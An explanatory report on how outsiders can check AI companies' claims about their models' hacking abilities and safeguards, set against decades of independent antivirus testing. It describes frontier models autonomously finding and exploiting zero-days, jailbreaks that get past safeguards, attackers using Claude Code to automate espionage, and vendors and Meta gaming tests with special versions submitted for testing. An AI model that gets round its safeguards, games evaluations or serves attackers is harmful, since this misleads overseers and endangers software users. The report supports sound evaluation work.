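# Independent verification of AI companies' claims about dangerous cyber capabilities

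## What do AI companies claim about their models' hacking abilities?

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its newest AI model could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and work out how to attack them, with no person guiding each step. The announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), rated the model "Critical", the higher of two levels on a scale of hacking ability that OpenAI created. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. OpenAI also said that its safeguards made the model fit for release, and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

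GPT-6 Astra is a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Frontier models read and write computer code, and a model that can repair a program can often find flaws that would let an attacker in. AI companies test their models for this ability and publish results in a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks that is released with the model. Outsiders can check some of those results but have to take others on trust. Which results outsiders can check matters to governments deciding whether to restrict such models, and to anyone who relies on software that a model could attack.

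### What "Critical" means, and who decided

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make the software do something it shouldn't. An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about yet, so no fix exists.

The rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

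- Equipped with tools, it can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, "of all severity levels", in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

"Hardened" describes systems with extra layers of defence, so a single flaw is rarely enough to break in. The lower level, High, already covers a model that automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or that automates finding and exploiting flaws useful in real operations. Much of the difference between the two levels therefore depends on adjectives. The definition doesn't give a number for "many" or list which systems count as critical.

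OpenAI itself decides when a model has reached a capability threshold in its framework. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, weighs the company's test results with other evidence, using what the framework calls "holistic judgment". The group then recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group can ask independent experts for an opinion but does not have to, and OpenAI also decides whether a model warrants outside testing.

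On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By September, it was claiming that the model had reached that level. The evidence for the stronger claim is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and varies considerably in quality.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI discounts this result because the flaws may have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one, and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public only after the model's training data ended. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and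 found and used two zero-days in the process.

The trials that OpenAI's own security experts ran on real products were more informative. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer the model ideas or steer its research. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections and run commands on the computer running it. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they had Astra attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also attacked the core of a hardened operating system, going from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

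OpenAI also hired Irregular, a private company that tests AI models for offensive hacking ability, to evaluate Astra on 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor solved 34. Some of Astra's solutions used zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

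That last finding seems hard to reconcile with the rating, since both of OpenAI's conditions depend on systems being "hardened". The two results need not conflict, because the targets, the time allowed and the tools may all have differed. OpenAI withholds the names and settings of the products its experts attacked, because some may still be unrepaired, so a reader cannot tell whether Irregular's "fully hardened" is a stricter standard than OpenAI's "hardened". OpenAI and Irregular both observed Astra finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real, widely used software. The broader claim that it can do so across *many* hardened and critical systems rests on OpenAI's judgement.

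### A claim of danger and a claim of protection

OpenAI's September announcement includes both capability claims and safeguard claims. Capability claims are about what a model can do without restrictions, while safeguard claims are about how well the company's protections stop people from using the model for harm. The two kinds of claim require different evidence and can be wrong in different ways.

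One sentence in the announcement reads, "Astra discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities and turned them into working exploit chains." An exploit chain is a series of exploits, each of which makes the next possible. An outsider could confirm the claim by running the chain against a clean copy of the product. The product's maker could confirm part of it by acknowledging that the flaws were real and new. Full records of the session would show whether a person had helped. The claim would be wrong if the flaws were already public, or if the attack worked only on a weakened copy, as OpenAI's experts found with their own first browser result. One good demonstration can establish an ability, but a failed attempt proves much less because another tester with more time or better tools might succeed. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of capability tests as a lower bound.

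The same announcement also makes a claim about safeguards: "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". However many attacks the safeguards block, the next one could still succeed, and a single successful method can seriously undermine the claim. Testers mainly look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on all the requests tested, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new one for each task.

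Even a jailbreak might not refute OpenAI's sentence as written. The company defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and nobody can wait for harm on that scale to test the claim. OpenAI also gives no threshold for "sufficiently". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 rulebook, argues that a standard of minimising risk sufficiently would suit any level of danger and so specifies very little. This is a fair criticism of the wording but less so of the evidence behind it, because OpenAI also publishes narrower results that someone could contradict, such as a refusal rate of 91.5% on a fixed set of hostile cyber requests.

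The two kinds of claim also apply to different states of the same model. A tester wants the safeguards off or loosened when measuring ability, but needs them as ordinary customers would meet them when measuring protection. Astra's scores on the fresh V8 flaws come from Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's version for approved security professionals, and not from the standard product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the two states separate names. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that they are the same model. Fable, for general use, has additional safeguards, and Mythos, for vetted users, relaxes some of them. Anthropic measures the underlying ability on Mythos. Its safeguard claim is about Fable, for which it says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity". That claim is easier to test than OpenAI's sentence, provided that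 outsiders know and accept how Anthropic grades severity.

### What the tests consist of

Much of the older evidence for capability claims comes from capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained hacking exercises that a model solves by finding a hidden piece of text. They are cheap to run and easy to score, but many are now too easy for the best models. OpenAI retired its own CTF set before rating Astra because the set was saturated, meaning top models scored too high for it to tell them apart. A more demanding test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a tester can try an attack of many steps, from gaining access to reaching a goal such as stealing a particular file.

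A score also applies to only one version of a model. During training, developers save copies known as checkpoints (Anthropic calls them snapshots), and later checkpoints of the same model can behave differently. This caused confusion in the spring of 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models. Some observers thought it was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while others thought it was far ahead. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to checkpoints. Some published scores came from an early checkpoint that was close to GPT-5.5, and others came from the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which hid the gap.

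### Each company keeps its own scale

Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview resembles OpenAI's first condition for Critical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 7 April, says it could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic judged this serious enough to withhold the model from general sale and offer it only to selected partners, for defensive work, under Project Glasswing.

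Yet Anthropic did not assign this hacking ability a level under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework. The card applies the policy to known chemical and biological weapons, new weapons of the same kinds, misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) and the automation of research. Anthropic concluded on these grounds that catastrophic risk remained low. The card covers hacking in a separate chapter. The decision against general release was the most drastic restriction Anthropic had yet placed on a model, but a footnote states that it "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

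By June Anthropic was also referring to thresholds. At the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos-class models had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". This cannot be converted into OpenAI's Critical level, which has two written conditions. Google DeepMind (2025) uses "critical capability levels" in its safety framework, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels". OpenAI uses "Critical" to describe a model's ability, while Anthropic uses "critical severity" to describe a failure of safeguards. A buyer therefore learns little about which model is better at hacking by comparing two companies' labels.

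### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Frightening claims about a model's hacking abilities can be good advertising, because a model that finds flaws human experts have missed is worth money to anyone with software to defend. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with a commitment of up to $100 million in usage credits for Project Glasswing. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. Epoch AI collected the public evidence and concluded that the abilities were more than hype. It judged the model a clear advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less sure of an advance in finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at this and the surge in discoveries might reflect increased spending.

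A company can also justify keeping a model from most customers by claiming that it is dangerous. The company may simply be cautious, but restricting access also lets it choose who benefits from the model and leaves fewer outsiders able to check the claim.

A company could also be tempted to play down an ability that would trigger delays and extra safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. For Astra, OpenAI delayed parts of the development and the release and added monitoring that uses significant computing power. It also warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A company whose model is just below such a threshold has reason to interpret ambiguous results as falling short of it.

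Companies mostly have a commercial incentive to be optimistic about their safeguards, because a favourable verdict permits release. OpenAI declared the danger and said it was under control in the same announcement. Declaring the danger created an obligation, which OpenAI met by declaring the danger under control. Under the company's rules, the same leadership makes the final decision on the safeguards. Competition adds to the incentive. If a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection, the framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, remains more protective than the rival and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

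None of this shows that a particular claim is false. But motives help in weighing the evidence, because an admission that hurts a company's case deserves more credit than a boast. OpenAI made two such admissions when it warned that its perfect ExploitBench score may be inflated and published the failures against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. However, OpenAI decided how much of Irregular's work to summarise in its system card.

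### The outside testers, and a comparison with antivirus software

Besides Irregular, three bodies do much of the outside testing of frontier models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK government, runs its own CTFs and cyber ranges and publishes scores for models from several companies. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST. METR, a research organisation, focuses on how much work models can do without human help. Anthropic drew on METR's tests of its Mythos models when judging automated research rather than hacking.

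This kind of testing is new, but outside testers have checked antivirus software for decades. Vendors have disputed the testers' methods, gamed the tests and gone to court over them. In 2008, vendors and testers founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which later produced an industry standard. Many of the questions now raised about testing AI models came up first in antivirus testing, including who pays the tester and whether customers get the version that was tested.

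The comparison with antivirus vendors is limited. A vendor claims only that its product protects against malicious programs. Other people write those programs, and a tester can collect them without the vendor's help. An AI company claims both that its model is dangerous and that its safeguards contain the danger. To check the first claim, a tester usually needs the model with its safeguards loosened, and if the company keeps the model on its own computers, only the company can provide that access.

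## How do outsiders test antivirus software?

Antivirus software tries to recognise malicious programs, or malware, and stop them before they do damage. A laboratory can test a product by exposing it to malicious and harmless files and counting its mistakes. The detection rate is the share of malicious samples that the product catches, and a false positive is a harmless item that it wrongly reports as malicious. To interpret the results, a reader needs to know which files the laboratory chose, how many it used and what it did with them.

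### One test, step by step

Virus Bulletin, a British company, describes in its *VB100 Methodology* how it tests Windows antivirus products for the VB100 certificate. The details below come from version 1.4. Tests in 2026 follow version 1.7, but the test plan that Virus Bulletin (2025) filed for them has the same main stages.

The laboratory collects between 1,000 and 2,000 malicious Windows programs recently in circulation. It also draws 100,000 harmless files at random from a much larger store. At least a quarter of these are Windows programs, both popular and obscure, and the rest are other types of files.

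Testers then have to confirm that the malicious samples really are malicious. A damaged file that no longer runs is harmless, so counting it would penalise a product for correctly leaving it alone. Virus Bulletin checks the samples after testing a product on them, and discards the results for any that are unsuitable. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, checks beforehand. According to its *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test*, it uses only samples that it has already analysed in its own sandboxes, which are isolated systems where a program can run under observation. It also leaves out "potentially unwanted" programs, because people disagree about whether they count as malware.

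Virus Bulletin's engineers install the product on a clean copy of Windows in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. They keep the default settings where they can, because most customers do. If a vendor asks for a change that could affect the result, such as more sensitive scanning, the laboratory can refuse it or disclose it in the report. The engineers save the machine's state, return to it before each test, and let the product download its latest updates.

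To test the product, the laboratory runs a small program of its own that downloads each file, saves it to disk and reads it back. At each stage the program calculates the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The engineers then tell the product to scan the remaining files, and the program checks every file again. Virus Bulletin counts a detection if the product has blocked the download, refused access to the file, deleted it or altered it. Failing to detect a malicious file is a miss, and detecting a harmless one is a false positive.

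A product earns an A+ for detecting at least 99.5% of the malicious samples, an A for 97%, a B for 90%, a C for 85% and a D for 75%. It fails if it detects less than 75%, or if it raises false alarms on more than 0.05% of the harmless files (50 out of 100,000).

Before publishing, Virus Bulletin sends the vendor a preliminary report with the hashes of the files its product misclassified. The vendor has at least a week to object, for instance that a sample was corrupted, and Virus Bulletin makes the final decision. Such disputes can be common and still have little effect on the results. In one AV-Comparatives test with about 38,000 samples and 21 vendors, nine vendors gave feedback and raised a total of 38 disputes. AV-Comparatives accepted 25 of them, but no ranking or award changed.

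Vendors enter VB100 voluntarily and pay to take part, but they cannot withdraw once data collection begins. Virus Bulletin publishes the result whether the product passes or fails, unless a technical fault spoils the data. On the 2026 schedule, the report appears about three weeks after testing starts.

### Choices that change the result

Testers never run the malicious programs in the VB100 procedure. The product has to recognise them as stored files, which testers call static detection. Many products also have defences that only act later, by blocking a dangerous web address or stopping a program that starts to behave suspiciously. Static testing gives no credit to a product that misses a disguised file on disk but stops it when it unpacks itself in memory.

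The alternative is to run live attacks and check whether they harm the computer. In a history of its first 20 years, AV-Comparatives (2024) describes moving gradually toward this approach. It began in 2004 by having products scan stored files offline, later replaced that test with one that also runs the files, and in 2009 added a "Real-World Protection Test" against active threats. The latest round, AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), exposed 20 products to such attacks and checked whether each threat could alter the system.

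Live attacks resemble what customers face, but each one takes more time and equipment, so a laboratory can run fewer of them. In its *VB100 FAQs*, Virus Bulletin defends static testing by arguing that more test cases reduce the effect of chance on the score. It also argues that virtually all products catch common threats at the static stage. It concedes that its test covers only part of a product's protection, and advises buyers to read other laboratories' reports too.

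The age and origin of the samples also matter. For years many testers relied on the WildList, a shared catalogue of malware that researchers had seen infecting real computers. Security professionals had checked every entry, so vendors had little to dispute. But the list came out only once a month, and everyone knew what was on it. Marx and Dessmann (2007), of the German laboratory AV-TEST, objected in *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* that it covered only viruses and worms, which copy themselves. By then criminals had largely moved on to Trojan horses, programs that pose as something harmless and may steal passwords. AV-Comparatives added that the list still contained some very old threats, and that the vendors keenest to keep it were those whose products would do badly on larger sets of samples. AV-Comparatives had an interest in making these criticisms because it sold tests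 on larger sets.

John Hawes, Virus Bulletin's test director at the time, answered such critics in *A commitment to quality and reliability* (2008). He pointed out that no list could include every piece of malware, and said VB100 was meant as a regular check on a vendor's competence and reliability. That is a reasonable defence of a minimum standard, though a buyer who saw the VB100 logo on a box could easily take it to mean more than that.

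Virus Bulletin later published figures that help to settle how much the choice of samples mattered. For Virus Bulletin's *VB100 certification report* (2020), it tested 41 products on 1,401 WildList samples and on a separate set of 1,000 recent ones, which did not count towards the certificate. All 41 passed. One of them, VirIT eXplorer PRO, caught every WildList sample but only 71.5% of the others. The critics were right that a product could pass on the WildList and do badly elsewhere. But another 39 products scored at least 99.1% on the second set, so for nearly everyone the change of samples made little difference. (The result for the remaining product was lost to a technical failure.)

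Virus Bulletin has since switched to testing with malware that it has mostly encountered itself. Vendors find it harder to prepare for a private collection, but outsiders have to trust the laboratory's judgement about which malware is typical. In 2013, AMTSO, the joint body of vendors and testers, tried to avoid the WildList's delays with a shared list that updates in real time.

Known samples are a bigger problem in AI testing than in antivirus testing, because recognising last month's malware is part of an antivirus product's job. A model that recalls a published exploit has shown little about whether it can find a new one. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on published browser flaws has this problem.

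Laboratories also differ in how they use their test results. VB100 is a pass-or-fail certificate, and products certified in different years have met quite different standards. The certificate once required a product to detect everything on the WildList with no false positives. eWeek reported that McAfee's business product failed a test on Windows Vista over a single sample, after Virus Bulletin had called its detection rates "dependably excellent". By 2020 a product could miss 0.5% of the samples, and under the later grading system it can miss a quarter of them and still pass with a D.

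Virus Bulletin tells readers not to use its results to rank products, partly because it doesn't guarantee that competing products face the same files at the same time. AV-Comparatives and AV-TEST invite comparison by putting many products through the same programme and publishing the scores side by side. AV-TEST (2016), for example, tested 23 home products over the same two months. It used current public versions with default settings and let them update and consult their vendors' online services. A fair ranking requires equal conditions, but even then the differences between scores may not be real.

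### How much does a small difference mean?

Suppose a laboratory exposes two products to the same 400 malicious samples. Product A misses two and product B misses six.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples missed | 2 of 400 | 6 of 400 |
| Detection rate | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 98.2% to 99.9% | 96.8% to 99.3% |

The laboratory wants to know what share of all the malware in circulation each product would detect, but it has only 400 examples. Another 400 would probably have given slightly different scores. A confidence interval is a range around a product's score that allows for this variation. If the laboratory repeated the test many times with fresh random samples and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the product's true detection rate.

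The simplest formula for the interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of samples. For product A it gives a range of 98.8% to 100.2%, but a detection rate cannot exceed 100%. The formula works badly when a rate is close to 0% or 100%, as antivirus scores usually are. The table therefore uses Wilson's formula, a standard alternative that always gives intervals between 0% and 100%.

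The two intervals overlap between 98.2% and 99.3%, so both products could have the same true rate. Overlap alone doesn't settle whether the difference is real, but a more direct check also suggests it could be chance. If the products are equally good and no sample fooled both, each of the eight misses was as likely to be A's as B's. Like eight coin tosses, they would split six to two, or more unevenly, about 29% of the time. If A's two misses were also among B's six, only four samples separate the products, all in A's favour, and four coin tosses land the same way one time in eight. Statisticians usually call a difference real only if equally good products would produce such a result less than one time in twenty. A is still more likely to be the better product, but a league table with A first and B fifth would suggest a much clearer difference than the test found.

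Testing more samples would narrow the intervals. If A missed 20 of 4,000 samples and B missed 60, the detection rates would be the same as before, but the intervals would shrink to 99.2–99.7% for A and 98.1–98.8% for B and would no longer overlap. However, a larger test reduces only the effect of chance. If the laboratory's collection contains too many easy samples, collecting ten times as many in the same way would make the estimated detection rates more precise, but they would still be too high.

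The same calculation can be used for AI models. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, which gives an interval of 32–45%. Its predecessor solved 34, which gives 11–20%. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, but the intervals don't measure whether the challenges resembled real attacks.

A detection rate also needs to be read alongside a false positive rate, because a product that called every file malicious would detect 100% of malware and be useless. AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test March 2016* (2016) warns that products prone to false alarms achieve higher detection rates more easily. The laboratory added false alarm tests partly to stop vendors from gaining points with oversensitive settings, and it still publishes them. Its *Details of False Alarms* (2026), from a test in March, notes that no product is immune to false alarms.

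Even a false positive rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false alarms over a million harmless files. Suppose a company has those million files and 100 malicious ones, and its antivirus product catches 99 of the malicious files. Its staff face 1,099 alarms, 91% of which are false. They may start to ignore the warnings, or lose a program they need when the product deletes it.

Small tests can easily miss false positives. A product with a 0.1% false positive rate would make no errors on 100 harmless files about nine times in ten. On 100,000 files it would raise around 100 false alarms, twice what VB100 allows. This is why Virus Bulletin uses far more harmless files than malicious ones.

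### Do the scores predict protection in use?

Laboratory tests leave out the user, who may ignore a warning, install a dubious toolbar or plug in an infected USB stick. Researchers in Montréal and Ottawa tried to include the user by modelling a study on a clinical trial. *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) followed 50 people for four months as they used laptops in their daily lives.

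The researchers recruited participants through posters and newspaper advertisements on a university campus and chose a mix of students, workers and unemployed people. They sold each participant an identical laptop at a reduced price, so that people would treat it as their own, and paid them to come to monthly sessions. Every laptop had a Trend Micro antivirus product that sent its detections to the researchers' server. At the monthly sessions, the researchers used other diagnostic tools to search the laptops for anything the product had missed.

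The product detected 95 separate threats on 19 laptops, belonging to 38% of the participants. The researchers also found 20 suspected infections that it had missed. In a fuller analysis, *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*, Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018) counted all 20 as misses, spread over 10 laptops, which gives a detection rate of 83% (95 of 115 threats). Two laboratories, one of them AV-Comparatives, had scored Trend Micro at 98% and 99% for the same period.

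Much of that gap depends on what counts as a threat. Of the 20 misses, 12 were unwanted software and seven were adware, which mostly showed advertisements or redirected web searches. The other was a fake antivirus program that demanded payment. The researchers point out that the score rises to 92% without the unwanted software, and say it was unclear whether the adware was really malicious. Excluding the adware as well raises the score to about 99%, the same as in the laboratory. AV-Comparatives says it leaves potentially unwanted programs out of its tests, so part of the difference may come from counting different things.

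The researchers also had to use judgement in sorting the cases. In 2013 they classed two of the 20 suspected infections as clean, but by 2018 they had changed their minds. They named the product as Trend Micro's home package in the first paper and as its business package in the second, which makes it harder to know how closely the laboratory scores correspond. The sample was also small, and one participant accounted for 28 of the 95 detections. Trend Micro helped to fund the work, but there is little reason to suspect that it influenced the findings, since they were so unflattering to its product.

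The study is stronger evidence that infections depend partly on users. It counted participants as experts if they had set up a home network, built a web page and installed an operating system. The experts' odds of encountering malware were about 5.5 times those of the others, perhaps because they spent more time online or took more risks. The confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 29.7, so the effect could be very large or almost nothing.

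A study of one product cannot show which product protects people best. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues estimated that a comparison would need at least 200 participants per product for at least four months. A trial of the 20 products in AV-Comparatives' 2026 consumer test would therefore need at least 4,000 people.

Later researchers avoided the cost by using data from computers already in use. At a conference in 2016, Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues, including a Microsoft researcher, presented a method for comparing products under real-life conditions. The 2018 paper also describes a comparison based on reports from Microsoft's security tools on millions of Windows computers. In that comparison, a product's performance varied significantly with the user, the environment and the type of malware. With so many computers, chance has little effect on the results, but people in such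 a study choose their own antivirus product. If careful users prefer one brand, that brand will look better than it is. A trial could avoid this by assigning products at random, as the researchers had originally proposed.

Laboratory scores are therefore useful for spotting a product that does badly against ordinary malware, but the field evidence gives much less support for treating a 99% score as a 99% chance that a particular person will be protected.

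### Testing against a whole attack

Attackers who target a company seldom rely on one malicious file. They may get into a single laptop through a deceptive email, gain more rights on it, move to other machines and finally steal data. A security product that misses the email can still stop the attack later. AV-Comparatives therefore began a separate test for business products in 2020. For its *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test* (2025), it put 12 products through 50 attack scenarios with three phases: gaining a foothold on one computer, spreading through the internal network, and reaching the data or systems the attacker wants.

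*Toughest Test Yet* (2026), the laboratory's announcement of the 2026 results on 15 September, reports that 11 of 14 products passed. It begins by describing how, in September 2025, Anthropic disrupted a state-linked group that had used its Claude Code model to automate up to 90% of an espionage campaign. Some details come only from DoNews' *AV-Comparatives 2026企业防护测试揭晓*, a machine-written news summary in Chinese. It says that the test used 50 scenarios, some built with the help of AI, and that the 11 products earned the highest certificate by scoring at least 92% for overall protection.

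A test like this is much closer to a real break-in than scanning stored files, but it has far fewer cases. If the score were a simple count of attacks stopped, 92% would mean 46 out of 50, with a confidence interval of about 81% to 97%. A product that stopped 45 would miss the threshold by one scenario. AV-Comparatives also designs the scenarios instead of drawing them at random from real attacks on companies, so the interval doesn't account for any uncertainty about how typical they are.

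## How have companies gamed tests, and how were they caught?

A vendor that prepares its product for a test can make the score misleading, even if the laboratory uses many well-chosen samples. Within about a week in the spring of 2015, three laboratories caught two Chinese vendors doing this.

### Qihoo 360 and the engine its users didn't get

Qihoo 360's PC security products had about 500 million monthly users, mostly in China. Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* reports that the company, after years in the middle ranks of Western tests, had just tied for first place with Bitdefender and Kaspersky in an AV-TEST trial. Its product contained four detection engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious. Qihoo had developed one of them, QVM, and licensed another from Bitdefender, a Romanian competitor.

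On 20 April 2015, an anonymous article in Chinese accused Qihoo of cheating AV-Comparatives. *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (He Yini, China Daily, 2015) reports that the article appeared on a publishing platform owned by Baidu, which sold a rival antivirus product. AV-Comparatives began an investigation, which AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin joined.

The laboratories compared the default settings of the products Qihoo had submitted with those of the products it offered to users, and published the result on 30 April in a joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*. Every submitted product had the Bitdefender engine on and QVM off. As far as the laboratories could tell, every version generally available in Qihoo's main markets had QVM on and Bitdefender off. Users could change these settings, but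 most don't. The laboratories' test data suggested that the users' version would protect people considerably less well and raise more false alarms. The laboratories revoked every certification and ranking they had given Qihoo that year.

The way the laboratories got the software may be partly to blame. Computerworld's *Antivirus test labs call Chinese security company cheat* reports that they received it from Qihoo because it was hard to find outside China. But downloading it might not have helped, since the joint statement says some copies with the test settings were on "ostensibly public" parts of Qihoo's websites.

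Qihoo denied cheating. It said it had "explicitly declared" the configuration on submission, and that the laboratories had confirmed it. Qihoo said it left Bitdefender's engine off in the public version because most of its users had less powerful devices, a limit that didn't apply in a laboratory. It also argued that Western laboratories counted some harmless Chinese add-ons as malware, and that all Chinese vendors modified their products for foreign tests. The South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports that the company then withdrew from all three laboratories' tests.

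Qihoo's claim that it declared the setting has some support. AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test September 2014* (2014) noted months earlier that Qihoo used the Bitdefender engine. In a forum thread on the case, *Testing bodies AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations* (2015), one member quoted a test report saying that Qihoo had entered a product with "no QVM engine". So at least one laboratory knew which engine it was testing, but that alone would not have told it that customers had a different one. According to the laboratories, Qihoo confirmed that difference only after several requests.

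The withdrawal didn't last, as Virus Bulletin's *Qihoo 360 Antivirus in VB100* lists the product in three reports from 2016. By October 2017, AV-TEST was testing two configurations of Qihoo's Total Security separately. According to AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360*, the product earned 1 point out of 6 for protection with its default engine and 4 with the Avira and Bitdefender engines. These scores are for a later version, so they don't measure the gap in 2015, but they show how much the choice of engine could matter.

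### Tencent and the names of the test programs

Qihoo responded to the investigation by accusing Baidu and Tencent of similar tricks. The laboratories found settings labelled with the names of test laboratories in both companies' products, and similar ones in Qihoo's. They saw no sign that the settings gave Baidu or Tencent a significant advantage, and accepted the two companies' explanations. Tencent got into trouble over a different test, in which AV-TEST measured how much a product slows down a computer.

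Andreas Marx, chief executive of the testing laboratory AV-TEST, said in iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* that his testers became suspicious when Tencent's speed improved markedly from one month to the next. They found that the product skipped its checks on the programs AV-TEST used to measure speed, which it recognised by their file names. Some of these programs were common, such as Acrobat Reader, but others were fairly obscure. Each month the list of skipped programs grew to include those in the next test. When AV-TEST renamed its programs, Tencent's product became much slower.

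In The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015), John Hawes, then chief of operations at Virus Bulletin, suggested that Tencent had kept up with the testers because its software sent so much data back to the company that they could hardly keep their choice of programs secret.

Tencent also lost its awards for 2015, but for a different fault from Qihoo's. According to the laboratories' announcement, reproduced in *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* (Cluley, 2015), all recent public versions contained the tuning. Customers therefore had the same product as the laboratory, and comparing the two copies, which had exposed Qihoo, would have revealed nothing. The score was misleading because the product treated the test programs differently from most other software. The tuning could also make customers less safe, since an attacker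 could give a malicious program one of the exempt names.

A reader commenting on Cluley's article blamed the testers for not using random file names from the start. This would have taken little effort, and AV-TEST's renaming showed that the method worked. The test's poor design made Tencent's tuning possible, but that doesn't make the resulting scores any more accurate.

### Cylance and the files that weren't malware

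Customers can test security products themselves instead of relying on a laboratory, but they need malware to test with. In November 2016, an engineer at a large company was comparing products when one vendor, Cylance, supplied an archive of 48 samples. Cylance was an American company that used machine learning to recognise malware. Sean Gallagher reported this in Ars Technica in April 2017, and Low (2017) reposted the article in *Lawyers, Malware and Money*.

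Cylance's Protect flagged all 48 files as malicious, while its competitors flagged most of them. The engineer examined the files and found that seven weren't malware, according to a passage quoted in TechSpective's *Don't shoot the messenger Cylance didn't break AV testing* (2017). A competitor that caught all the real malware and ignored those seven files would have scored 41 out of 48, or 85%. Protect would have scored 100% because its seven false positives would have counted as detections.

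Cylance's *The truth on broken samples* (2017) admits that the company distributed broken files, "but only by accident". Cylance had been automatically altering known malware to change its hash, so that products couldn't recognise it from a list of known hashes. Some of the altered files no longer ran. Cylance made the samples for its own testing, then began sharing them with partners and prospective customers. It said it had since started checking that each altered sample worked, and it urged customers to collect samples from many places and test for themselves.

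Cylance also reasonably objected that if other testers collect files because antivirus products already call them malicious, those products will naturally score close to 100%. TechSpective defended Cylance on similar grounds, arguing that the company had not caused the problems with antivirus testing. But one commentator told SecurityWeek that even a shared list of verified samples would give more accurate results than a single vendor's files when so many of them were duds.

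These accounts don't prove that Cylance meant to mislead anyone, but the comparison was unfair either way, and the engineer discovered this only by inspecting the files. Professional laboratories routinely make such checks, but a customer trying out products may not have the time or skill.

Qihoo submitted a special version, Tencent tuned its product to the test, and Cylance chose the test material. A vendor can also take many tests and publish only the good results, unless the tester publishes failures too, as Virus Bulletin does. AI developers have had opportunities to do all of this.

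### Meta's customised Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its head of generative AI advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", in a post that the programmer Simon Willison copied on his weblog. That score put Meta in second place, but the model people could download was a different version. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests, which showed that the experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer"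 that this version was customised to please human voters. It then added the standard version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Meta told reporters that it experimented with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site's rules didn't expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". Like Qihoo, Meta had disclosed something about the tested version without making clear that the score didn't apply to the version people would use.

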